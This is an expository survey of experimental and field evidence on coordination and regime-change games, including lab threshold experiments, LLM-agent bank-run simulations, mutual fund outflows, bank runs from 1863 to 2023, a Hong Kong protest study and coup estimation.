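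When the safe payoff was 20, students who had first played with a safe payoff of 50 had cutoffs about 5 points lower than students who had started at 20. Few people are needed for success at prizes above 50, so the first group had seen coordination work. The theoretical threshold depends only on payoffs and information, not on past play.

### Does public information make attacks unpredictable?

When everyone knew the prize, cutoffs did not vary widely across groups. With a safe payoff of 20 and the harder target, these groups began to succeed at prizes between 33 and 48, although theory allowed any point from 20 to 76. Groups with private signals began to succeed between 38 and 50. A single cutoff separated failed from successful attempts in 24 of 26 half-sessions with a known prize, but in only 9 of 24 with private signals, where random errors made the results less regular.

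Knowing the prize made attacks a little more common. It lowered the prize at which groups began to succeed by about 2.5 points, which raised the chance of a successful attack by about 3 percentage points. Students also wasted fewer attempts and earned more. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) concludes that the outcome is about equally predictable under both kinds of information.

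This is good evidence against the idea that public information by itself makes behaviour erratic. It is weaker evidence against the older theory of self-fulfilling crises, which says only that groups could differ. Students who read the same instructions at the same university may well expect the same things of one another, and the experiments included nothing like a bad earnings report or a run at another bank.

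The experiment also compared two extremes, whereas the condition for a single equilibrium applies when people have public and private signals at once. Cornand gave players both in an experiment reported in *Speculative Attacks and Informational Structure*. The public signal became a focal point, which made crises less likely and more predictable. The two experiments gave different results on whether public information makes attacks more common, but neither found the predicted instability.

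### How much people give up to take part

In the first experiment, the prize and the number of people needed changed together. In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) kept both constant and varied only the safe payoff. The prize was always 15 euros, and the safe payoff rose in ten steps from 1.50 to 15 euros, so c was the safe payoff divided by 15. The players were 174 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in groups of 4, 7 or 10, and 86 people at a meeting of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, in Cologne. They learned no results until they had made all their choices, and the students were paid for one choice picked at random.

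The largest safe sum that people turn down measures how much they value taking part. The table gives these sums, in euros, for groups of 10 in Frankfurt. I calculated the first two columns of predictions assuming people care only about the average payoff.

| People needed | Uniform belief | Each of the others tosses a coin | Payoff-maximising equilibrium | Average student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 10.50 | 13.65 | 15 | 9.40 |
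| 7 of 10 | 6.00 | 3.80 | 15 | 6.50 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.50 | 0.03 | 15 | 4.00 |

The uniform belief comes closest in all three rows, but students reacted less to the number of people needed than it predicts. In the hardest game, they gave up far too large a safe sum to act. Even when the safe sum was only 1.50, ten randomly chosen Frankfurt students had a 2 percent chance of all acting. Most people overestimated the chance of success when many were needed and underestimated it when few were. As a result, someone who used the uniform-belief cutoff would have earned nearly the maximum possible against these opponents.

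The students also chose between the same safe sums and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of paying 15 euros. On average they valued the lottery at about 7.50 euros, less than its average payoff of 10, so they disliked risk. They valued a game that needed four of ten people more than the lottery, and they valued one that needed seven of ten less than the lottery. People who avoided the lottery also tended to avoid the games.

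Outcomes differed between places even when the payoffs and the critical mass were identical. In a group of seven that needed five people, with a safe sum of half the prize, the chance of success was 13 percent in Frankfurt, 68 percent in Cologne and 83 percent in Barcelona. Payoffs predicted outcomes better at the extremes, and in 43 percent of the games the result could be predicted with an error of less than 5 percent in all three places.

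The experiment cannot show whether a person willing to give up little to take part expects others to stay out or dislikes unknown odds, as in the theory of ambiguity described earlier. *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, 2022) later introduced a method for separating these explanations, which compares the same choices when the uncertainty comes from other people and when it does not.

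### Ten chances to join

In these experiments, everyone had to decide at once. Duffy and Ochs (2012), in *Equilibrium selection in static and dynamic entry games*, compared that setup with one in which people could wait. They recruited 520 students in Pittsburgh, who played in groups of 10 for about 20 dollars each. The payoffs followed the earlier design, with safe payoffs of 20 and 50 and a prize whose value everyone knew. In the version with waiting, students had ten rounds to join and saw after each round how many others had joined. Nobody could leave after joining, and the group's final size decided whether the attempt succeeded.

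As in the earlier models of waiting, the outside option in an early round includes the chance to join later. The theory still predicts that people will join early, because an early joiner can draw in others.

If only one more person is needed in the last round, anyone still out will join, because joining guarantees success. If two are needed in the round before, one person can join and rely on another to follow. The same argument works back to the first round. If waiting reduces the payoff even slightly, the only equilibrium that survives this reasoning is for everyone to join immediately whenever the prize is larger than the safe payoff.

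| Smallest prize at which people act | Safe payoff 20 | Safe payoff 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory for one round (uniform belief) | 42 | 62 |
| Theory for ten rounds (payoff-maximising equilibrium) | 21 | 51 |
| One round, if each of the others acts with probability 2/3 | 38 | 52 |
| Students, one round | 30 | 52 |
| Students, ten rounds, free to wait | 29 | 50 |
| Students, ten rounds, waiting costs half a point per round | 26 | Not tested |

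(The experiment rounded up the number of people needed, which would raise the 42 to 44.)

Students behaved almost the same in both versions. Their cutoffs were well below the one-round theory, and at a safe payoff of 20 they were above the ten-round theory. Duffy and Ochs conclude that economists may not lose much by modelling such decisions as if people made them all at once. This may be too strong when waiting is costly, because students then joined more often at nearly every size of prize, and their average cutoff was 4 points lower than with one round. Each version had only six sessions with a safe payoff of 20, and cutoffs ranged from 18 to 38 across those sessions, so the experiment could easily miss a real difference of 4 points.

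Raising the safe payoff from 20 to 50 raised the one-round cutoff by 22 points, close to the 20 that the uniform belief predicts. The theory again predicted the change better than the level. The 2/3 rule predicts the level correctly when the safe payoff is 50 but not when it is 20, where these students were bolder than those in Frankfurt and Barcelona.

The experiment is closer to Dasgupta's model of early and late investors than to a model of repeated attacks on one regime. Each attempt succeeded or failed once, after the last round, so students could not attack a regime again after learning that it had survived.

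### More accurate signals

The threshold of 1 − c does not depend on how accurate private signals are, but accuracy does matter when the payoff of a successful attack depends on the state, as the prize does in these experiments. Iachan and Nenov (2014), in *Information Quality and Crises in Regime-Change Games*, show that less accurate signals then make attacks more common if the state affects the payoff of success more than the payoff of failure.

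Suppose a person sees a signal of 40 about the size of the prize, and an attack would succeed if the prize is in the upper half of its possible range. If the signal's error can be up to 10, the average prize in a successful attack is 45. If the error can be up to 20, the average is 50. A person whose attack fails gives up the same safe payoff in both cases, so the less accurate signal makes attacking more attractive. In a bank run, a less accurate signal makes withdrawing less attractive, because the state matters mainly to those who stay in a bank that survives.

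Helland, Iachan and colleagues (2021), in *Information quality and regime change*, tested the prediction with 160 students in Norway, who played in groups of 10 with a safe payoff of 20. Half of the groups had signals with errors of up to 10, for which the theoretical cutoff is 41.4. The others had errors of up to 20, for which it is 37.8. Contrary to the theory, the students' cutoffs were significantly higher when their signals were less accurate. The payoff-maximising rule of acting on any prize above 20 cannot explain this either, since it ignores strategic risk.

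Other experiments found that people become more cautious when they know less. Students in Frankfurt and Barcelona had higher cutoffs with private signals than with a known prize. Helland and colleagues report that Michal Szkup and Isabel Trevino found the same reversal in a two-investor game when they varied the accuracy of the signals. Szkup and Trevino explain it through "sentiments", meaning that people become more pessimistic about what the other person will do when they are less certain about the state.

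Helland and colleagues explain it instead by a form of limited reasoning called level-k thinking. A level-0 player follows some simple habit, a level-1 player expects everybody else to be at level 0, a level-2 player expects everybody else to be at level 1, and so on. Suppose that in a large crowd with the same payoffs, level-0 players act whenever their signal is above 20, the safe payoff. If signal errors are at most 10, enough of them act to succeed at any prize above 27.5. If errors can be as large as 20, more of them see low signals and stay out, so they succeed only above 32. A level-1 player therefore acts on signals above 29.5 in the first case and above 31.2 in the second. Less accurate signals make this player more cautious because they make level-0 players' actions less coordinated.

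The explanation produces cutoffs as high as those in the experiment only if it also assumes that players dislike risk. Dislike of risk alone could not cause the reversal, since it only weakens the effect that the standard theory predicts. Both explanations came after the surprising result, so they still need tests on new predictions.

Two other findings make limited reasoning more plausible. According to Helland and colleagues, Terri Kneeland (2016) found that level-k thinking fits the Frankfurt and Barcelona data better than full rationality does. They also describe a two-person experiment by Antonio Cabrales, Nagel and Roc Armenter (2007), in which players with private signals converged to the single equilibrium, which takes only four rounds of deleting bad choices to reach.

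Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) report in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* that Heinemann (2024) found only limited support for the theory as a predictor of which equilibrium people choose. Similarly, in the experiments covered here, the theory correctly predicts which way cutoffs move when the safe payoff or the number of people needed changes, but it is often wrong about their level and is wrong about the effect of accuracy.

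### What the laboratory cannot show

The stakes were small, with most students earning around 20 euros in a session and no single prize worth more than about 15 euros. Heinemann and colleagues recommend the uniform-belief cutoff only for prizes up to about that size, because people are likely to take fewer risks with larger ones. For a depositor risking life savings or a protester risking freedom, c could be well above what the same payoffs would imply for a student in a laboratory.

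The groups were also small, with 4 to 15 people. When the fraction needed for success stayed the same, group size hardly affected students' choices, but it did affect their chances of success. With a safe sum of 1.50, all members of a group of four Frankfurt students would have acted 37 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a group of ten. In a crowd of thousands, chance hardly affects the share who act, so an attempt that needs two-thirds of the crowd will nearly always fail if 60 percent are willing to act and nearly always succeed if 70 percent are. Success rates from the laboratory would therefore not carry over to large crowds even if each person behaved the same way.

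The experimenters announced the payoffs, so all participants knew the safe payoff and knew that the others had the same one, whereas a speculator has to guess what other speculators would earn by staying out. The safe payoff also did not depend on the outcome, so this design left out free-riding on a successful revolt, arriving too late in the queue at a failing bank, and a central bank raising interest rates in response to an attack. The experiments show how people behave when the outside option is fixed, but they cannot show how often it is fixed outside the laboratory.

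### Language models in place of people

Two studies replaced the human players with large language models. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven models in games with 15 depositors of a bank, eight creditors of a borrower, or 15 backers of a crowdfunded project that needed 14 of them. The bank failed in 77 percent of games and the borrower in 83 percent, although both could have survived. The project failed to launch in only 23 percent, and its backers got their money back in that case. When depositors could form coalitions with binding commitments, bank failures fell to 26 percent. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, had a model play depositors who could read one another's posts, and found that more connections between them made runs more likely and faster. These results are evidence about the models, and neither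 study can show how a human depositor would weigh a safe payoff against a bank that might fail. In the first study, every participant in a game was a copy of the same model, so their choices were probably more alike than those of 15 people would be, and none of them had any money to lose. Rajan and Ruaño found broadly similar patterns in data from a human experiment, but they treat their model as a starting assumption about depositors that needs such checks. Both studies are relevant to markets in which models make these decisions for their owners.

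## Evidence from banks, funds, protests and coups

In a real crisis, an economist can see how many people acted and whether the status quo fell, but not the strength of the regime, the private signals or the payoff of staying out. Suppose two currencies collapse. One had a strength of 0.5 and speculators faced a relative cost c of 0.4, while the other had a strength of 0.7 and c was 0.2. Each strength was below its threshold of 1 − c, so an economist could not tell from the collapses alone that one currency was stronger and the other costlier to attack.

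The payoffs that determine c can also change during a crisis. Suppose a depositor with 100 in a bank would get 102 by staying if the bank survives. With deposit insurance, staying might still pay 99, after some delay, if the bank fails, so the depositor stays if the bank is at least 33 percent likely to survive. An uninsured depositor who would recover only 60 needs a 95 percent chance of survival. If a rival bank then offers 101 for money that moves, the insured depositor needs a 67 percent chance instead of 33. For a protester, the risk of punishment works like an uninsured loss, and it can also change from week to week.

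People acting together is also weak evidence that they are reacting to one another. Depositors may leave a bank on the same morning because each has read about the same losses, not because each fears the others will leave. Chen, Goldstein and Jiang (2010), in *Payoff complementarities and financial fragility*, add that models with several equilibria are hard to test with data, and that many economists thought them untestable because they rule nothing out. The paper therefore compares investors who had strong reasons to worry about what others would do with investors who had weak ones.

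### Investors leaving mutual funds

A mutual fund invests its customers' pooled money, and customers can redeem their shares on any day at a price based on that day's closing market prices. The fund usually sells assets to pay them only afterwards, so the customers who stay bear most of the cost of those sales. Redeeming therefore pays the same however many others redeem that day, which makes it about as close to a fixed outside option as financial markets offer. Staying pays more when more of the others stay.

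Using earlier estimates of trading costs, Chen and colleagues calculate that when investors withdraw a fifth of a typical fund's money in a month, those who stay lose about 0.37 percent of theirs. The loss is larger if the fund holds assets that are hard to sell, such as shares in small companies or in a single emerging market. Chen and colleagues classified 1,227 of 4,393 equity funds as illiquid in this sense and studied flows of money between 1995 and 2005.

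Among funds that had underperformed the market, liquid funds lost 0.27 percent of their assets in the next month for each additional percentage point of monthly underperformance, and illiquid funds lost 0.41 percent. Illiquid funds began to have net outflows when they underperformed by 0.8 percent a month, compared with 1.6 percent for liquid funds.

Illiquidity added 0.20 to the sensitivity in funds with mostly small investors, but only 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, in funds with mostly institutional investors. This fits the theory of large players, since an investor who owns much of a fund can prevent much of the damage by staying.

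Chen and colleagues found no evidence that poor performance lasted longer in illiquid funds, which would have made bad returns worse news there. They looked at ordinary funds without heavy outflows and at 142 closed-end funds, whose investors cannot withdraw money. Institutions reacted more strongly to illiquidity when a fund's other investors were mainly small ones (an extra 0.34) than when they were mainly institutions (−0.03), a difference that more alert customers in illiquid funds would not easily explain. This comparison is the study's best evidence that investors respond to one another, although the 0.34 is significant only at the 10 percent level.

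Goldstein, Jiang and Ng (2017) found a similar pattern in corporate bond funds, where outflows respond more to bad performance when the fund holds illiquid assets or the whole market is illiquid.

These flows are mostly small movements in calm months, not runs. Past performance and the other variables explain only about 3 percent of the variation in flows among underperforming funds. To protect themselves, illiquid funds hold more cash and are more likely to restrict redemptions. A 2005 rule let funds charge up to 2 percent for quick redemptions and keep the fee, which directly lowers the outside option.

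### Depositors in the same bank

Comparing depositors within one bank holds the bank's strength constant, so differences in behaviour must come from the depositors' own payoffs, information or habits. Using such data, Iyer and Puri (2012) found that depositors were more likely to run if they had uninsured money, were close to the insurance limit or had weak ties to the bank, as reported in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner 2024). Insurance covered all or nearly all the money of depositors close to the limit, so they may have doubted the insurance or disliked the delay in getting their money.

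In *A Tale of Two Runs*, Iyer, Puri and Ryan (2016) studied a bank that faced one run when its risk of insolvency was low and another when the risk was high. Bank staff and depositors with loans from the bank were less likely than others to run when the risk was low, and more likely when it was high. These staff and borrowers probably knew more about the bank. In both episodes, customers with older accounts ran less and those who made frequent transactions ran more. A run can therefore include both people who react to the bank's condition and people whose behaviour hardly depends on it.

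### March 2023

Cipriani and colleagues looked for runs in confidential records of payments between American banks. Departing depositors have to send their money somewhere, so a run shows up as an unusually large net outflow. They counted a run when a bank's outflow on any day from 9 to 14 March 2023 was more than five standard deviations beyond its normal level. Among 663 banks with enough payments to judge, 22 met the test. Only two banks failed in those days, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank.

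A few large depositors caused the outflows. The value of payments leaving the affected banks roughly quadrupled, while the number of payments rose by only about 20 percent. The system that handles most small transfers showed almost no change.

| | Banks with a run | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deposits without insurance | 49% | 39% |
| Capital, as a share of assets | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Cash, as a share of assets | 3.7% | 6.6% |
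| Publicly traded | 82% | 37% |

Weak banks were more likely to have a run, but weakness was a poor predictor of which banks would have one. Of the 602 banks without a run, 148 were in the worst tenth on exactly one of four measures of weakness, and another 37 were on at least two. Many of these weak banks did not lose an unusual amount of money. Of the 22 banks with runs, 9 were not in the worst tenth on any measure.

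Cipriani and colleagues called the unexplained variation "largely a sun spot outcome", which would favour a model with several equilibria. But they reached this conclusion by elimination, using balance sheets from the end of 2022. A model with a single threshold can produce the same pattern if depositors had information that was not in the balance sheets, or if public news was slightly worse for one bank than for another. In the June 2026 revision, Cipriani and colleagues describe a role for both fundamental and non-fundamental causes.

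About 7.6 percent of listed banks had a run, compared with 1.0 percent of unlisted ones, and the difference hardly shrinks after allowing for size, capital and deposits. This suggests that public information mattered. A falling share price is a public signal, but only nine of the 30 banks whose shares lost more than 20 percent had a run. On Friday 10 March, the outflows came mostly after the government announced that Silicon Valley Bank had failed. The announcement may have helped depositors coordinate, or it may have given them information about similar banks, and the payment data cannot separate the two effects.

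The banks also changed the payoffs while trying to survive. The median bank with a run lost deposits worth 4.0 percent of its assets and took on new borrowing worth 4.5 percent. Three months later, these banks had recovered their deposits but were paying about 0.4 percentage points more interest on them than other banks. A higher rate makes staying more attractive, so a bank may have survived partly because c fell during or after the run.

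### Seventy years of American runs

Data on failed banks leave out every run that a bank survived. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, filled this gap by using language models to search 372 million newspaper articles. They found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934, before federal deposit insurance.

Most of these runs did not end in failure. A run raised a national bank's chance of failing that year by 38 percentage points, from a normal level below 1 percent. After a run, banks in the weakest tenth failed 59 percent of the time, while those in the strongest tenth seldom did.

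The standard models have trouble explaining runs that banks survive. In Diamond and Dybvig's model a run destroys the bank, and the same is true of Goldstein and Pauzner's when depositors' signals are almost exact. Correia and colleagues account for survival with a simple model in which a bank can close temporarily and pay for an examination that proves it solvent. The bank in the fund-manager example has deposits of 100 and cash of 10, so it is solvent if its loans are worth at least 90. If failure destroys 20 percent of the loans' value, a run can ruin the bank whenever the loans are worth less than 112.5. If an examination costs only 5 percent of the loans' value, the bank can save itself when they are worth at least about 94.7, so a panic can ruin it while it is solvent only if they are worth between 90 and 94.7.

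In 28 percent of the runs that banks survived, newspapers reported a temporary closure. While a bank is closed, depositors cannot withdraw, so the bank has suspended the outside option. It is not clear how much these closures helped. According to Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, full closures and examinations appeared more often in runs that ended in failure, while surviving banks more often paid all depositors who came, borrowed from another bank or gave a public sign of strength.

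The cleanest test uses 53 runs on national banks that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion, with no bad news about the bank or the economy. These runs most closely resemble the panics in Diamond and Dybvig's model. About 11 percent, only about six, ended in the bank's failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. This suggests that a mistaken rumour can start a run on a sound bank but will rarely make it fail. Runs were also less likely to end in failure when they followed runs on other local banks, and more likely to when they followed local business failures.

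It is harder to say whether the weak banks were already insolvent. *Bank Failures* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that most failed banks with runs probably were, because they repaid so little afterwards. But the failure itself can reduce what a bank repays. If the loans in the example are worth 100, the bank is solvent by 10, but after a failure the loans bring in 80 and depositors get back 90 of their 100. Only a recovery below 82 would show that the bank was insolvent before the run, and that figure depends on the assumed 20 percent loss. Bank examiners mostly blamed bad assets, which supports the review's conclusion without relying on this calculation.

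Runs on weak banks were followed by a fall of about 5 percent in a measure of local manufacturing, but runs that began in confusion had no significant effect.

The next table compares three explanations of runs. Under the first, depositors respond only to expected losses and ignore one another.

| Finding | Losses only | Panic with a single threshold | Several equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak banks have more runs | Fits | Fits | Fits if the bad equilibrium is likelier at weak banks |
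| Many equally weak banks have none | Fits if depositors saw differences that economists did not | Fits on the same condition, or if public news differed | Fits |
| Illiquidity matters mainly where small investors dominate | Does not fit | Fits | Fits only with an added rule about which equilibrium occurs |
| Strong banks have runs and survive | Fits if depositors misread the news | Fits only if signals are inaccurate or the bank can defend itself | Fits only if the bank can defend itself |

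Of the findings in the table, the mutual fund result best separates panic from weak fundamentals. None of the findings rules out models with several equilibria, because a modeller can always add an assumption about how often each equilibrium occurs. Some theorists assume that panics are more likely at weak banks, and their models make nearly the same predictions as a model with a single threshold and some random variation.

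### A protest in Hong Kong

All these theories assume that acting becomes more attractive as more others act. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption before the march of 1 July 2016 in Hong Kong, one of the city's yearly protests against the rule of the Chinese Communist Party. Earlier studies had found that social networks and mobile phones increased turnout at protests in Russia and Africa. But people can use them to learn when a march starts and why others are angry, as well as how many will come, so these findings don't isolate the effect of expected turnout.

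A week before the march, the researchers asked students at one university whether they planned to go and how many of their fellow students they thought were planning to. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the 1,234 students who completed the study that the true figure was 17 percent. Two weeks later, they asked who had gone.

Among the 873 students who had guessed too low, those who learned the true figure raised their estimates of turnout and were less likely to march. Among the 361 who had guessed too high, those who learned it lowered their estimates and were more likely to march. In both groups, then, students were less likely to march when they expected more of the others to go. Students might also have taken a high figure as a sign that the cause was good or that the researchers approved of marching, but either would have made them more likely to march. Turnout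 was self-reported, although a separate test suggested that these students answered sensitive political questions honestly.

Free-riding alone does not explain why a student would be less willing to join a larger march. Everyone in the city would share any concession, and one student cannot affect whether the march wins it, so the concession does not affect the choice between marching and staying at home. Something else must make marching less attractive relative to staying at home when the crowd is large. Suppose the standing a student gains among friends by marching is worth 3 if the march is small and 1 if it is large, while the risk of a police crackdown subtracts 1 in a small march and 2 in a large one. The student then gains 2 by joining a small march and loses 1 by joining a large one.

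Cantoni and colleagues found suggestive evidence for both motives. Students expected a crackdown to be likelier at a larger protest, and those who marched after learning that turnout would be low had friends with more extreme views than other marchers did. Students who were more public-spirited were also more likely to protest. They may want to help the march reach the size it needs, and see less reason to go if others will get it there.

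If people behave this way, the first condition in the proof of a single attack threshold does not hold. But the study does not show that people behave this way in a revolution. The march was part of a long movement in a city that still protected basic rights of association, and no government was about to fall that day. Cantoni and colleagues expect people to encourage one another in a single uprising that will either remove a dictator or be crushed, which is the situation a regime change game describes.

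In a follow-up, *Persistent Political Engagement* (2019), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues gave randomly chosen students an indirect incentive to attend one protest. Students who attended because of it were also more likely to attend a year later, although their political views had not changed. Staying at home can therefore affect what a person does in later protests. Setting its payoff to zero in each separate game ignores this effect.

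### Estimating the model itself

Another approach is to find the parameter values with which a model best reproduces what happened. Schroth, Suarez and Taylor (2014) did this with a model of debt runs over time, for lenders' decisions in the crisis in asset-backed commercial paper, a form of short-term debt secured by loans and other assets. Baker and colleagues did it for coups, using a game of regime change with a single threshold.

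Their data cover about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021 and include 839 country-years with a coup attempt, of which 376 succeeded. In the model, taking part in a successful coup pays b, taking part in a failed one costs k, and not taking part pays zero. Only the ratio of b to k affects behaviour, so Baker and colleagues set k to 1. If people have very accurate signals, the regime falls at strengths up to

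θ* = b/(1 + b)

This equals 1 − c. In the running example, acting gains 6 or loses 4, so b is 1.5 and the threshold is 0.6.

Baker and colleagues separate the gain from a coup, b, from its feasibility by assuming that each country-year has two stages. In the first, an attempt takes place if b is positive but not if it is negative. In the second, the regime's strength decides whether the attempt succeeds. The frequency of attempts then identifies b, and the success rate among attempts identifies strength. They also assume, to help separate the two, that coup-proofing (rulers' measures to protect themselves against coups) affects strength but not b.

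Baker and colleagues find that b is lower in countries with higher incomes, faster growth, more democracy and longer-lived regimes. It has also fallen over time, and in the model this decline explains why attempts have become rarer while their success rate has changed little. The estimates of regime strength are less precise because they rest only on the years with an attempt. The estimate for coup-proofing has the wrong sign, as if it made regimes weaker, and Baker and colleagues suggest this is because threatened rulers adopt more of it.

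The results depend heavily on the assumption about attempts. Real plotters may give up because a regime looks too strong. In the model, the absence of attempts implies that plotters had little to gain, so the low b inferred for rich, long-lived regimes may partly reflect those regimes' strength.

Setting the payoff from staying out to zero also makes changes in b ambiguous, because b depends on the outside option. If staying out pays 8 instead of 6 in the running example, acting gains 4 or loses 6, and b falls from 1.5 to 0.67 even though a successful coup pays the same as before. Rising incomes could reduce coups in this way, by raising the payoff from staying out. Harsher punishment would also lower b, because b is the gain from success divided by the loss from failure. The estimates cannot separate these causes. They allow the outside option to differ between countries and years but hold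 it fixed within each attempt.

Baker and colleagues also estimate how accurate people's signals are from the size of the attempts. They treat conspiracies as having at most 10 percent participation and popular coups as having at least 90 percent. All 198 conspiracies failed, and 71 of the 82 popular coups succeeded. In the version without country characteristics, the signals have a standard error of about 1.02. This is below the limit of 2.51 for a single equilibrium, but very large for signals about strengths between 0 and 1. The estimate also depends on the 10 and 90 percent cutoffs. The method assumes a single equilibrium, and the data do not confirm it.

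Baker and colleagues use their estimates to calculate how history would have differed if one characteristic had been one standard deviation higher. They include 398 country-years with coups and complete data on the other variables.

| Change | Attempts | Failed coups | Successful coups |
|---|---|---|---|
| More democracy | −7% | −8% | −6% |
| More coup-proofing | None | −12% | +16% |
| More reliable information | None | −0.2% | +0.2% |

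The two entries of "none" follow from the assumption that attempts depend only on b. The result for coup-proofing follows from the puzzling sign of its estimate, so it doesn't give a ruler reason to abandon such measures. More reliable information mainly reduces the number of failed popular coups, from three to about one, but these are too few cases to support a general conclusion.
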